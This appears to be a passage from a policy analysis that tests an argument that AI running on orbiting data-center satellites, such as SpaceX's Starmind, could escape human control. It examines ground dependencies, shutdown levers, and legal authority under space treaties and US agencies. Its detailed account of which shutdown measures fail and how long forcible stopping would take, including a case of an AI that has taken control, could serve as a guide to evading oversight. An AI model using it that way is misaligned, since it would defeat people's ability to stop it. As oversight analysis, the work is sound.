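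A single AI system that only needed somewhere to run would require much less. A 200-kilowatt satellite, which could probably hold a trillion-parameter model, would weigh two to eight tons. Its launch would cost $7 million to $27 million at Falcon 9's price per kilogram, and its chips another $2.4 million to $4 million at van Berkel's hardware prices. SpaceX's AI1 design may be too big for a Falcon 9, as the Starlink V3 is, so a buyer might need a more compact design or several smaller satellites. Many governments and large companies could still afford a dozen 200-kilowatt satellites at today's prices.

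## What satellites still need from the ground, and how they could be stopped

A government or company that bought a dozen large satellites would still need a ground segment to run them. The escape argument's third premise is that computers in orbit could run without one, and its fifth is that they could not be stopped by force in time. Both premises depend on how long the satellites could keep computing without support from Earth and how quickly force could reach them. Losing one kind of support may stop a satellite from computing within days, while losing another may not matter for ten years.

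### Commands and restarts

Li and colleagues describe computing in orbit as a service that people run from Earth. Besides the usual monitoring, engineers install models, schedule work around contact with ground stations, and undo updates that go wrong. The team tested the update step on BUPT-2, a Chinese satellite, using software that sent only the changed parts of a program. This cut transmission time by 57% on average, and every update came through correctly.

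A satellite does not need this attention every minute. Many satellites spend hours between contacts, so they point their panels and charge their batteries automatically. The chips would probably cause the first trouble. At the error rate in Google's proton-beam test, a memory error would stop one GPU on a 72-GPU satellite about every day and a half. If the software can restart the chip, the satellite loses only a few minutes of work, but if an engineer on the ground has to do it, about 20 of the chips would have stopped after a month out of contact.

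Most satellites also have a safe mode. After a serious fault, the satellite switches off everything except its radio, heaters and pointing controls, and waits for instructions. On an AI satellite, the chips would go off first because they use most of the power. An AI satellite with an ordinary safe mode that no longer received commands would therefore stop computing at its first serious fault, which might come after a week or several years.

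How long a satellite can run without commands depends largely on what its operator wants, because this can be set in software before launch without adding weight. The operator could program the satellite to recover from most faults without help, or make the chips shut down unless a signed message arrives from Earth every few days.

### Traffic, models and spare parts

SpaceX plans to connect its Starmind satellites to Earth through Starlink, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. If the satellites lost that link, customers would lose the service at once. The chips could still run jobs they already had, but nobody would receive the results.

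A model can run without updates. The copy of Gemma 4 on Google's prototype will work as long as the chips do, although a business that never updated its model would gradually lose customers to newer ones.

Hardware failures set a firmer limit. Turyshev assumes that the operator will replace failed satellites rather than repair them. At the failure rate of Meta's cluster, a satellite with 72 GPUs would have a hardware failure about once a month. If every failure were permanent, about 30 chips would still work after five years and 13 after ten. In data centers on the ground, a restart fixes many such failures, so the chips may last longer. But a failed pump or power converter could stop all 72 at once.

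### How long a satellite stays up

Even at 500 kilometers there is a trace of air, which slows a satellite and makes it sink. For a satellite on a circular orbit,

meters lost per second = air density × (2.2 × frontal area ÷ mass) × speed × distance from Earth's center

The 2.2 in the formula is a typical drag coefficient for a satellite. The table applies the formula to a three-ton satellite, the mass Starcloud plans, with average air densities. New Atlas reports that SpaceX's design has 110 square meters of radiators, and that its solar panels produce up to 250 kilowatts. At Turyshev's 300 watts per square meter, the panels would cover about 830 square meters. The satellite might present 30 square meters to the air if it flew with its panels and radiators edge-on. If it tumbled, it would present about 470 on average.

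| Starting altitude | Time to fall, edge-on | Time to fall, tumbling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2 years | 2 months |
| 600 km | 12 years | 9 months |
| 800 km | 190 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 km | 1,200 years | 80 years |

These are rough averages. The air at 500 kilometers is about ten times denser when the Sun is active than when it is quiet, so the shortest times could easily be wrong by a factor of three. For a satellite that keeps its panels pointed directly at the Sun, the time is somewhere between the two columns, because the Sun is rarely at a right angle to its orbit.

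Starmind's licence covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. A satellite that lost control at 500 kilometers would fall before most of its chips had failed. At 1,002 kilometers, the chips would fail within a decade or two, but the dead satellite could stay in orbit for centuries. According to an FCC order (2018), SpaceX earlier asked to move 1,584 planned Starlink satellites from 1,150 kilometers to 550, which shortens a dead satellite's time in orbit from many centuries to a few years.

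A satellite would take a long time to run out of propellant. An electric thruster with an exhaust speed of 20 kilometers per second would use about two kilograms a year to keep the edge-on satellite at 500 kilometers, or about ten if the panels tracked the Sun exactly. At higher altitudes it would use almost none.

SpaceX told the FCC that each satellite would keep enough propellant to dispose of itself, either by entering the atmosphere or by climbing above 2,000 kilometers. The climb from 500 kilometers would take about 100 kilograms of propellant. An operator that skipped disposal could use that propellant to hold the satellite at 500 kilometers for ten years or more.

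SpaceX intends to park retired satellites in orbits so high that they would need more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 kilometers. It says it will remove all their leftover fuel and battery charge. Their solar panels would still be in sunlight, so SpaceX would also have to make sure that the computers could not start again.

### Collisions

A satellite needs data on what else is near its path. SpaceX's satellites calculate their positions using navigation satellites and other sensors, then report them to the ground. The company shares predicted paths with other operators and with the 18th Space Defense Squadron, a US military tracking unit. Its satellites move aside when the chance of a collision exceeds one in 100,000, a threshold that SpaceX calls ten times more cautious than the industry standard.

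FCC rules let an operator count a satellite's collision risk as zero while it can dodge effectively. The safety case for a million satellites therefore depends on nearly all of them staying under control. SpaceX estimates a less than one in 100 chance that small debris will disable a satellite and prevent its disposal, and claims a disposal success rate above 99%. At those rates, up to 10,000 of the million satellites could be stranded in orbit.

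Suppose that 10,000 of the three-ton satellites stopped steering while sharing a layer 50 kilometers thick at an altitude of 600 kilometers, in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, one of the two tilts in SpaceX's application. Once drift had scrambled their spacing, each would have about an 18% chance of a collision every year, and the fleet would have two or three collisions a day. This rough estimate multiplies the number of satellites per cubic meter by their size and their typical closing speed of nearly five kilometers per second. In a dawn-dusk orbit, where neighbors travel in nearly the same direction, the collisions would take longer to start.

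If the satellites shared their positions by laser, they could avoid one another without help from the ground. They would still need the catalog of everything else in orbit, which comes from radars and telescopes on Earth. Without it, if 1,000 other objects crossed the same layer, each satellite would have about a 0.6% chance of hitting one in a year. That risk might be acceptable for a single satellite, even over decades, but a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 60 satellites a year, scattering debris among the rest.

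Even small debris can do great damage at orbital speeds. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, calculates that a one-kilogram object moving at ten kilometers per second carries 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Low Earth orbit already holds more than a million pieces of debris between one and ten centimeters across. Marcy warns that collisions could set off a chain reaction, in which fragments hit other satellites and make more fragments, until millions filled the region between 500 and 600 kilometers up. His warning concerns data centers with panels four kilometers on a side, which would be far easier to hit than SpaceX's.

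The decay times suggest that the higher orbits are the greater worry. Air drag clears most debris from 500 kilometers within years, but a compact fragment at 900 kilometers can stay up for centuries. The FCC has not settled this part of SpaceX's plan. TechRadar reports that the company must submit more documentation before it deploys satellites outside the debris conditions the agency has already accepted, and that altitudes above 600 kilometers are a particular concern. SpaceX has promised to check each satellite at a lower altitude before raising it, according to the Los Angeles Times. A faulty satellite tumbling at 350 kilometers would fall in about three days.

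### Launches

An operator that cannot launch cannot replace the satellites it loses, and a failure in autumn 2026 showed how few rockets are available. On November 15 a Vulcan, the new rocket of United Launch Alliance (ULA), failed ten minutes into its flight and lost 40 of Amazon's internet satellites, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Leo Loses 40 Satellites as Vulcan Rocket Fails* (2026). It was the first of 38 Vulcan flights that Amazon had bought, and the investigation was likely to ground the rocket for months. Amazon had launched only about 12% of the satellites it needs for worldwide service.

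Vulcan uses the same main engine, Blue Origin's BE-4, as the New Glenn that exploded in May. ULA's preliminary findings suggest a problem with the fuel supply to those engines, according to BGR's *Amazon Lost 40 Leo Satellites During This Failed Rocket Launch* (2026). If the fault is in the engine itself, it could delay both main American alternatives to SpaceX.

*ULA Vulcan Fails to Reach Orbit, Losing 40 Amazon Satellites* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the US Space Force had moved four launches from Vulcan to SpaceX before the failure. Don Platt, who directs a spaceport education center at Florida Tech, estimated in WUSF's *Vulcan's Amazon delivery to orbit delayed for a day* (2026) that SpaceX probably has well over 90% of the launch market. That can only refer to the market open to Western customers, since China flies its own rockets.

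Florida had fewer launches that autumn for a different reason. SpaceX flew its last planned Falcon 9 Starlink mission from the state in August and moved later ones to California, according to WFTV's *SpaceX Ends Falcon 9 Starlink era in Florida and looks ahead to Starship* (2026). FOX 35 Orlando's *SpaceX launches satellites from Florida coast* (2026) reported 63 launches from Florida in 2026, against a record 109 the year before. The move was a business decision, made possible by SpaceX's pads on both coasts. Falcon 9 also flew less often overall. It had made 120 flights by November 11, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Launches Classified USSF-627 Mission From Vandenberg* (2026), a pace of about 140 for the year, down from 165 in 2025.

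Nearly all American launches of large satellites leave from a handful of pads in Florida, California and Texas. A government that closed those pads could end American resupply in a day, but this would not stop a Chinese operator's launches. The satellites already in orbit would also keep running. If 10% of them failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years.

### Levers on the ground and in orbit

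The table compares the ways of stopping a large campus on the ground with their nearest equivalents for a satellite.

| Lever | Campus on the ground | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Staff or the utility open a breaker, and the site stops when its batteries and generators run out | The operator commands the chips off or turns the panels away from the Sun |
| Entering the building | Police arrive within hours | Police can enter the control center but not the satellite |
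| Cutting the network | Network companies disconnect the cables | The relay network or ground stations refuse the traffic, and the computer may keep running |
| Withholding parts | Computing declines over months and years | Computing declines over years, since nobody can make repairs anyway |
| Seizure | Officials take over the site and its machines | Officials take over the company, its antennas and its command codes |
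| Destruction | An attack damages one site and its surroundings | An attack leaves debris that threatens other satellites |

Every method in the satellite column except destruction works through people and equipment on Earth. An AI satellite would be much easier to command than Voyager 1, but stopping it would depend far more on its operator's help than stopping a data center on the ground, which a utility can switch off even if the owner objects.

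### Gateways and jamming

A satellite operator can use its own ground stations or pay another company to relay its data. Turyshev describes fleets in which a few gateway satellites handle the traffic with Earth for all the others. In his group of 24 satellites, four are gateways, so losing them would cut off the 20 that compute from Earth.

SpaceX could, within minutes, disconnect a small company that rents capacity on Starlink, even if that company objected. Starmind is different because SpaceX owns the AI satellites, the relay network and the rockets. A single order to SpaceX could stop the whole system, but if SpaceX refused, no other company could shut it down.

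Shutting the ground stations by force would be slower and do more harm. Starlink has stations in many countries and more than 13 million customers, according to BGR, and Starmind uses the same stations. Starlink's satellites can also send data straight to a customer's dish. Closing the stations in one country would therefore disrupt internet service for ordinary people without isolating Starmind.

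An attack on ground equipment can still be very effective. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a network run by the American company Viasat, while the satellite that served them kept working.

Jamming means sending radio noise at a receiver until it can no longer pick out the real signal. It is quick and leaves no damage, since the link recovers when the jammer stops. It would have little effect on Starmind, because the satellites will mainly use lasers. Radio noise doesn't affect a laser receiver. The receiver's telescope also has a very narrow field of view and points at its partner satellite, so a laser on the ground would be shining from the wrong direction. The beams between satellites also stay above the clouds.

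The radio link is a backup, mostly for emergency commands. SpaceX told the FCC that the link would connect to Earth stations the company already has permission to use. The antenna figures in its technical filing imply a beam one or two degrees wide, which covers a patch of ground 10 to 20 kilometers across from an altitude of 600 kilometers. To block commands on their way up, a jammer outside that patch would need far more power than one inside it. The satellite would be in range of any one station for no more than five minutes per pass.

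Jamming the backup radio would matter most when the lasers had failed, but the operator would then need that radio to send a shutdown command. A government trying to stop the satellites by jamming could therefore block the shutdown command it had ordered.

### Reaching a satellite by force

A spacecraft can dock with another and push it elsewhere. In 2020, more than four months after launch, a servicing craft built by the American company Northrop Grumman docked with a communications satellite near geostationary orbit and took over its steering, as the satellite's owner had hired it to do. A craft sent against an unwilling operator would have to approach a satellite 70 meters wide that might be turning or moving away. It could then push the satellite lower or block its panels. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits at the same altitude travel in nearly the same plane, so one craft could visit several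 without using much propellant. But each visit would take days or weeks.

The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed a satellite of their own with a missile. A missile from the ground can reach low Earth orbit in minutes. In 2007 China hit a weather satellite of about 750 kilograms at an altitude of about 860 kilometers. The collision created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which are still in orbit.

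Attacking a large fleet this way would ruin the orbit for everyone, including the attacker. If 100 satellites at around 800 kilometers each broke into 3,000 pieces, the 300,000 fragments would outnumber all the satellites now in orbit by nearly 18 to one. If the fragments stayed in a layer 100 kilometers thick, one would hit each large AI satellite there about once every year and a half. Most hits would punch holes in the satellite's solar panels, which could keep working without some of their cells. The attacker would lose weather, imaging and communications satellites in the same region while much of the target fleet continued to compute.

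A nuclear weapon could disable many satellites at once. In 1962 the United States detonated a bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and the radiation it left in orbit ruined several satellites over the following months. Commercial chips behind thin shielding would be vulnerable to such radiation, but so would nearly everything else in low orbit, whoever owned it.

| Lever | Who holds it | Speed | Reversible? | Damage |
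|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | Operator | Minutes by laser, up to a week by backup radio | Yes | Lost computing |
| Command to leave orbit | Operator | About a month from 600 km | No | Loss of the satellite, small risk from falling pieces |
| Closing the relay or gateways | Relay company, or governments where the stations are | Minutes for the company, days or longer for governments | Yes | Service to other users |
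| Radio jamming | Mainly militaries | Minutes, while the satellite is in range | Yes | Emergency commands and nearby radio users |
| Servicing craft | A few companies and governments | Days or weeks per satellite, after months of preparation | Sometimes | Risk of collision |
| Anti-satellite missile | Four countries have tested one | Minutes per satellite | No | Debris for years or centuries |

The figure for leaving orbit is based on a three-ton satellite with an electric thruster that pushes with a quarter of a newton, about the weight of a large strawberry. The satellite would take three months to climb above 2,000 kilometers.

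### Stopping one gigawatt

Suppose the gigawatt is all on one campus and the operator wants to shut it down. Staff save the work, turn off the computers in groups to avoid disturbing the grid, and open the breakers. This takes less than an hour.

If the operator refuses to shut down, the utility disconnects the site and the backup generators start. Running a gigawatt on diesel takes about six million liters a day, or 200 tanker trucks, so the police can stop the trucks and wait for the tanks to empty. A site with its own gas turbines stops when the pipeline company closes a valve. If the site has neither, police can still enter it. An unwilling operator might keep a site running for a day or two.

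In this case the operator is again willing, but the gigawatt is spread over 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. One message through the laser network would reach them all within a minute or so, making this the fastest of the four shutdowns. If the lasers failed, the operator would use the backup radio. If each dish reached one satellite a minute, a single dish would need about a week to contact all 10,000, and ten dishes would need about 17 hours.

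If 1% of the 10,000 satellites did not respond, 100 would remain, with up to ten megawatts between them. The fault that kept them from responding would also have stopped some of them from computing. Bringing down the whole fleet would be a separate job, with a risk to people on the ground. FCC rules allow each falling satellite up to a one-in-10,000 chance of hurting someone, so 10,000 satellites at that limit would be expected to cause about one casualty.

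If an operator is unwilling to cooperate, the outcome depends on how far it takes the refusal. Managers who only ignore an order still have a control center and employees on the ground. Police can enter the building, and an engineer who agrees to cooperate can send the same message, ending the refusal within hours or days. The legal power to give the order depends on which country licensed the satellites.

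Stopping the satellites becomes much harder if nobody will or can send a valid command, because the operator has destroyed the codes, moved its staff abroad or lost control to an AI. Governments could then persuade or force the relay company to cut the connection, which would make the computers nearly useless to anyone on Earth within hours, but they could not quickly turn the computers off. Each satellite holds 0.01% of the fleet's gigawatt, so destroying all of them at one a day would take 27 years. Twenty servicing craft that each disabled one satellite a week would need almost ten years. Stopping launches would halve the fleet in three years if 20% of the satellites failed annually, or in six and a half years at 10%.

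A major military could stop a system of only a dozen satellites with twelve missiles, or with a few servicing craft working for some months. Most of the debris from twelve hits at 500 kilometers would fall within a few years. The fleets that are hardest to destroy need thousands of launches and a large company on the ground to run them. An owner that wanted to hide a small system in orbit could do without the large company, but tracking radars would detect each satellite, and replacing any that were lost would take another launch.

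## Who has legal authority over computers in orbit

A government needs legal authority to order a satellite operator to shut down. The escape argument's fourth premise is that no authority can do this effectively for computers in orbit. No country owns orbit, but satellites are still subject to national law, much as a ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. A company that runs satellites from an office in Texas is also subject to Texas law.

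### The space treaties

More than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and India, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bans countries from claiming territory in space, which gave rise to the idea that orbit is lawless, but three other articles provide most of the missing legal authority.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for its "national activities" in space, even when a private company carries them out. International law does not usually hold governments responsible for their companies in this way. The company needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate country, so a government that approved a satellite and then ignored it would be breaking the treaty. But the treaty does not define a national activity or the appropriate country, and it leaves each government to decide what supervision involves.

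Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a country is liable for damage caused by a satellite if it launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A 1972 convention added that the country must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault, but for damage in orbit only if it or its people were at fault. In 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada made a claim, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

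The 1972 Liability Convention covers death, injury and property loss caused by a space object, so it clearly applies to a satellite that falls on a house. If an AI running on a satellite broke into a hospital's network, lawyers could dispute whether the satellite had caused the harm.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. That country can therefore make laws about what happens on board, and its courts can enforce them against the operator. Launching a satellite does not change who owns it.

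Under the Registration Convention, in force since 1976, only a launching state can register a space object. A launching state is a country that meets one of the tests in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. If several countries qualify, they agree on which one registers the object. For example, the Indian company TakeMe2Space booked a place for a satellite on an American rocket. The United States is a launching state for that satellite. India is too if it counts as having procured the launch, and the two countries could then agree that India should register it.

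The registering country tells the United Nations when and where the satellite was launched, its orbit, and its "general function". The UN publishes this information but does not approve satellites. A country could accurately register a satellite running one of the world's most capable AI models as a data processing satellite.

### What American agencies check before a launch

The treaties bind governments, so a company deals with national agencies. An American company that wants to put AI chips in orbit faces three main sets of rules.

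The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches from American soil and launches by American companies elsewhere. It checks that the rocket is safe and reviews the payload, including who owns the satellite, what it will do during its life, and what encryption it will use. The FAA can block a payload that would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's treaty obligations. This is the broadest review any agency carries out, and an administration worried about AI in orbit could probably use it to ask which models a satellite would run. However, the FAA reviews a payload only once and has no general authority over what the satellite does afterwards.

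The FCC licenses a satellite's radios and reviews its plans for avoiding collisions and leaving orbit. On July 22, 2026, it replaced its satellite rules with Part 100. According to Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026), applicants now fill in standard forms and certify that they meet the requirements, so staff can approve simple cases quickly. Operators must also share location data for their satellites.

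The FCC's authority over satellites depends on their use of radio, and the lasers that satellites use are outside the legal definition of radio waves. A company could argue that a satellite communicating only by laser needs no FCC licence and therefore does not have to follow the FCC's debris rules. The FAA could still refuse to allow the launch. In practice, operators want a radio because a tumbling satellite cannot aim a laser.

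International radio rules require satellites to have a device that stops their radio transmissions immediately on command. This is the closest thing in space law to a compulsory off switch, but it shuts off only the transmissions, and the chips could go on computing.

The Commerce Department's export rules control who can receive chips and spacecraft. A company needs a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Under the same rules, launching an object into space is not an export, so a company can launch a satellite full of GPUs from Florida without an export licence, even though the satellite will regularly pass over China. Shipping the satellite to a launch site in India would be an export.

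The rules on renting out the chips are less clear. The Commerce Department has generally treated rented computing as a service rather than an export. In May 2025, however, it warned companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer in China was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This warning comes closer than any of the other rules to regulating what the computers do.

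The United States already regulates some satellites by function. Those that photograph Earth need a separate licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the government can restrict their pictures to protect national security. No agency issues a similar licence for computing. Mondaq reports that in July the Office of Space Commerce invited companies to express interest in having it certify novel space activities. Certification could become an opportunity to ask about AI.

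Data centers on the ground do not need a computing licence either. A county that approves one does not ask which models will run there.

### The Starmind order

SpaceX applied for Starmind on January 30, 2026, and the FCC approved it on November 25 in order DA 26-1273. "DA" stands for delegated authority, meaning that staff issued the order without a vote of the commissioners. Opponents can ask the commissioners to review it and, if that fails, go to court.

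The FCC's order granted SpaceX's application in part and deferred it in part, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). SpaceX can use six combinations of orbital altitude and tilt, the highest at 1,002 kilometers, although it had applied for altitudes up to 2,000.

For the backup radio link, SpaceX can use two bands, 18.8–19.3 gigahertz down and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz up. According to EconoTimes, it can use them only on an "unprotected, non-interference basis", so the satellites must not interfere with other users, and SpaceX cannot claim protection if others interfere with them. Both conditions apply even when the link is carrying a shutdown command.

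SpaceX must submit its final debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometers as an application to modify the licence, according to IBTimes UK. *Astronomers push back as SpaceX wins licence* (2026) reports that the FCC also put off deciding whether SpaceX can park retired satellites in graveyard orbits. In January, the FCC similarly approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites and deferred 14,988 others, including those above 600 kilometers, according to Forrester's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). The FCC will therefore have at least one more chance to attach conditions to Starmind, though under its rules they would probably concern debris.

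*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists four deadlines, and SpaceX loses its FCC authorization if it misses one.

| Date | Satellites in operation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | – |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 10% |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 50% |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

SpaceX has generous deadlines for Starmind, with 12 years to put half of it in orbit and 14 to finish. When the FCC first approved the second generation of Starlink in December 2022, it set deadlines of six years for half and nine for the rest, by the dates Forrester gives.

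The licence lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. If that happens in 2027, the licence will expire in 2042, less than two years after the deadline for the full constellation. SpaceX would then need a renewal, which would give the government another chance to review the system.

### The objections

Amazon's satellite company Kuiper, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse SpaceX's Starmind application. The FCC's order summarized one group of objections as "collision risk, disposal failures, and casualty risk", according to the Los Angeles Times. SpaceX replied in March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which opens with the growing demand for AI computing and the abundant sunlight in orbit. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable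 use of space, did not petition against Starmind but asked for a "robust technical review" of all such applications, according to Smith. It wanted the review to include the effects of so many launches and so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere.

The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The AAS answered that no other licensing agency can consider astronomy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that the FCC thought SpaceX's promise to work with the National Science Foundation was enough to protect optical astronomy. The licence does not require SpaceX to keep that promise, which the AAS also criticised.

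Environmental groups argue that the FCC violated the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Jan Hasselman of the legal group Earthjustice told Conley (2026), in *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*, that the FCC had "ignored the law so blatantly". *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (SatNews, 2026) reports that the agency had voted eight weeks earlier to exempt satellite licensing from these reviews.

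The groups may well sue, but they have a poor record in such cases. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a dark-sky group's similar challenge to Starlink's second generation. A court might rule differently on a million satellites, because the project is much larger.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr praised Starmind as a step into "the era of super intelligence", but the conditions of the FCC's order that Smith, EconoTimes and IBTimes UK list are about orbits, radio, debris and dates. The FCC thinks the brightness of a satellite is outside its jurisdiction, so it is unlikely to claim authority over the software on board.

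### Ground rules that do not apply in orbit

New Atlas compares Starmind to moving a factory out of town to avoid zoning ordinances. The table lists the main rules that an orbital data center avoids.

| Rule on the ground | Who decides | Nearest equivalent in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land use | City or county | Approval of altitudes and tilts by the FCC |
| Grid connection, including shutoff equipment in Texas | Utility, grid operator and state regulators | None |
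| Water supply and wastewater | Local water authority and state regulators | None |
| Air pollution from turbines and backup generators | State environmental agency | None for the satellite, though the FAA reviews launch sites |
| Building and fire codes | Local inspectors | None, apart from the FAA's payload review |
| Local ballot measures | Voters | None |

In November 2026, voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers, according to CBS News. Cole (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX Plan For One Million Orbital Data Centers Named Starmind*, counts roughly 40 localities. Towns cannot hold such votes to restrict satellites, though they can still object to the factories, launch pads and antennas that satellites need. But a company needs far fewer of these sites and can choose friendly places for them. SpaceX's Starship pads in Texas are next to Starbase, a town whose residents,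 mostly SpaceX employees, voted to incorporate it in 2025.

Most of these rules govern whether a company can build a data center and have little effect on one already running. A county that refuses a zoning permit in 2026 cannot control a model trained elsewhere in 2028. The grid connection is the main exception, because a utility can disconnect a working site. If computing moves to orbit, the public therefore loses much of its influence over where computing is located and how fast it grows, but only one strong means of stopping a data center that is already running.

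### AI laws

AI laws mostly regulate the companies that develop or use AI, and it makes little difference to them where the chips are.

| Law | Whom it covers | Link to a place | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI models or systems in the EU, and some others whose AI produces output that people use there | The market and the users | Fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market |
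| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | None for the chips | Fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most capable models | Development, deployment or operation at least partly in New York, in the version the legislature passed in 2025 | Sue for fines |
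| Illinois's law on AI in employment | Employers in Illinois | The job | Investigate complaints, which can lead to damages |

If SpaceX trained a model on Starmind and sold access to it in Paris and San Francisco, the EU AI Act would apply because it covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. SB 53 would apply because of the amount of computing used in training, whether the chips were in Memphis or 600 kilometers up. If an employer in Chicago used the model to screen job applicants, the Illinois law would bind the employer, who might not know where the model ran.

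These laws have the same gaps in orbit as on the ground. The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company that ran a model only for its own research could therefore avoid most of the Act in either place.

The legal remedies are also weak in an emergency. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Under the AI Act, the EU can take a model off its market. Neither law gives officials a direct way to switch off the chips of a model that has stopped obeying its developer, so they would have to rely on a court order or emergency powers.

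American warrants can reach data in orbit too. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over customers' data under a valid warrant, wherever the companies store it. Police cannot search a satellite in person, so they would serve the warrant at the company's office, and the company would have to download the files.

### Registering in a permissive country

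Shipowners often register their ships in countries such as Panama or Liberia, partly because the rules are lighter or the fees lower. An AI company might try to do the same with satellites. In 2021 Rwanda, which had hardly any satellites, filed plans for more than 300,000 with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The plans were linked to an American entrepreneur's company.

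Registering in a permissive country is harder for satellites than for ships, since only a launching state can register a satellite. A company might meet this requirement by setting up a subsidiary in the permissive country and buying the launch from there, although governments disagree about whether a private purchase counts as the country procuring the launch. The company would still need a rocket, and only about a dozen countries have put a satellite in orbit themselves. If the rocket were a Falcon 9, the FAA would review the payload regardless of who owned it, and the United States would be liable for damage, giving it a good reason to scrutinize the payload.

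In 2017 the FCC refused to let a startup called Swarm Technologies launch four satellites, each the size of a paperback, because it feared that radars could not track them. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. Although the FCC could not bring the satellites back down, it was able to penalize Swarm because the company was still in California. By the end of the year Swarm had agreed to pay the FCC $900,000.

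To escape these rules entirely, a company would need its staff, rocket, ground stations and registration all in tolerant countries. It would also lose customers, because a satellite operator generally needs permission in each country where it puts antennas or serves users by radio. The FCC requires this of foreign systems that want to serve Americans. A business that wanted to sell AI worldwide could not accept that loss, but a small group that only wanted somewhere to run a model might, if some government were willing to launch its satellites.

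Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation counted nine companies planning orbital data centers, five of them American. The other four will answer mainly to their own governments.

### Selling satellites abroad

An American company could legally launch a satellite fleet and then sell it. Each agency would have some authority over the sale. The FCC has to approve the transfer of a licence, and a foreign government cannot hold one. Under the export rules, transferring ownership or control of an ordinary satellite to someone in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, counts as an export. Selling it to a French company generally does not count as one.

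The treaties are harder to apply to a sale. The United States would remain a launching state forever, liable for damage even if a foreign company controlled the satellites. The buyer's country might be unable to register them because it had no part in the launch. When a Dutch company, New Skies, took over several satellites from the international organization Intelsat in 1998, the Netherlands told the UN that it was not a launching state and would not register them. It still accepted responsibility for them and claimed jurisdiction. This arrangement depended on the Dutch government's willingness, since nothing in the Registration Convention would have forced a less cooperative government to do the same.

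Bankruptcy could cause more trouble than a sale. If an operator failed and nobody bought its satellites, the country that registered them would keep jurisdiction, but nobody would be left to command them. A government that wanted them switched off would have to take over the control center before its engineers left.

### A government that protects its own system

If China registered a constellation, launched it on Chinese rockets, ran it for its army, and refused to discuss it, China would be responsible for it under Article VI and liable for physical damage, but other countries would have few ways to enforce this. Under Article IX they can ask for consultations if they expect the satellites to interfere harmfully with their own activities. A claims commission under the 1972 convention can only recommend a payment unless both sides have agreed that its decision will be binding. The UN Security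 Council can order a country to act, but China has a veto. Other countries would face the same limits with an American military constellation.

In such a case, outsiders have no authority that they could expect anyone to obey, so premise 4 is true for them. It is false for the government that owns the system, which can order its own staff to shut it down. The same limit applies on the ground, where American courts have no power over a data center on a Chinese military base and Chinese courts have none over one in Virginia. Orbit does make a physical difference, because the satellites pass over other countries all day and the missile tests showed that some of those countries could destroy them. Doing so without a strong claim of self-defense would probably be an illegal use of force.

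### Power and willingness

Starmind, at least, is subject to plenty of law, because SpaceX is an American company using American rockets and an FCC licence. The FCC can start proceedings to revoke a licence, normally giving the company at least 30 days to respond, or less if lives or property are at risk. In a declared national emergency, the president can close radio stations under American jurisdiction. Congress wrote that power with radio in mind, so it would cover SpaceX's radio ground stations more clearly than its lasers or the computers in orbit. A court could also order the company's managers to send the shutdown command and jail them for contempt if they refused.

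It is less clear whether anyone would use these powers. The FCC does punish operators, but on a small scale. In 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite in too low a disposal orbit, the agency's first penalty over space debris. A fine of that size would be negligible for a company as large as SpaceX.

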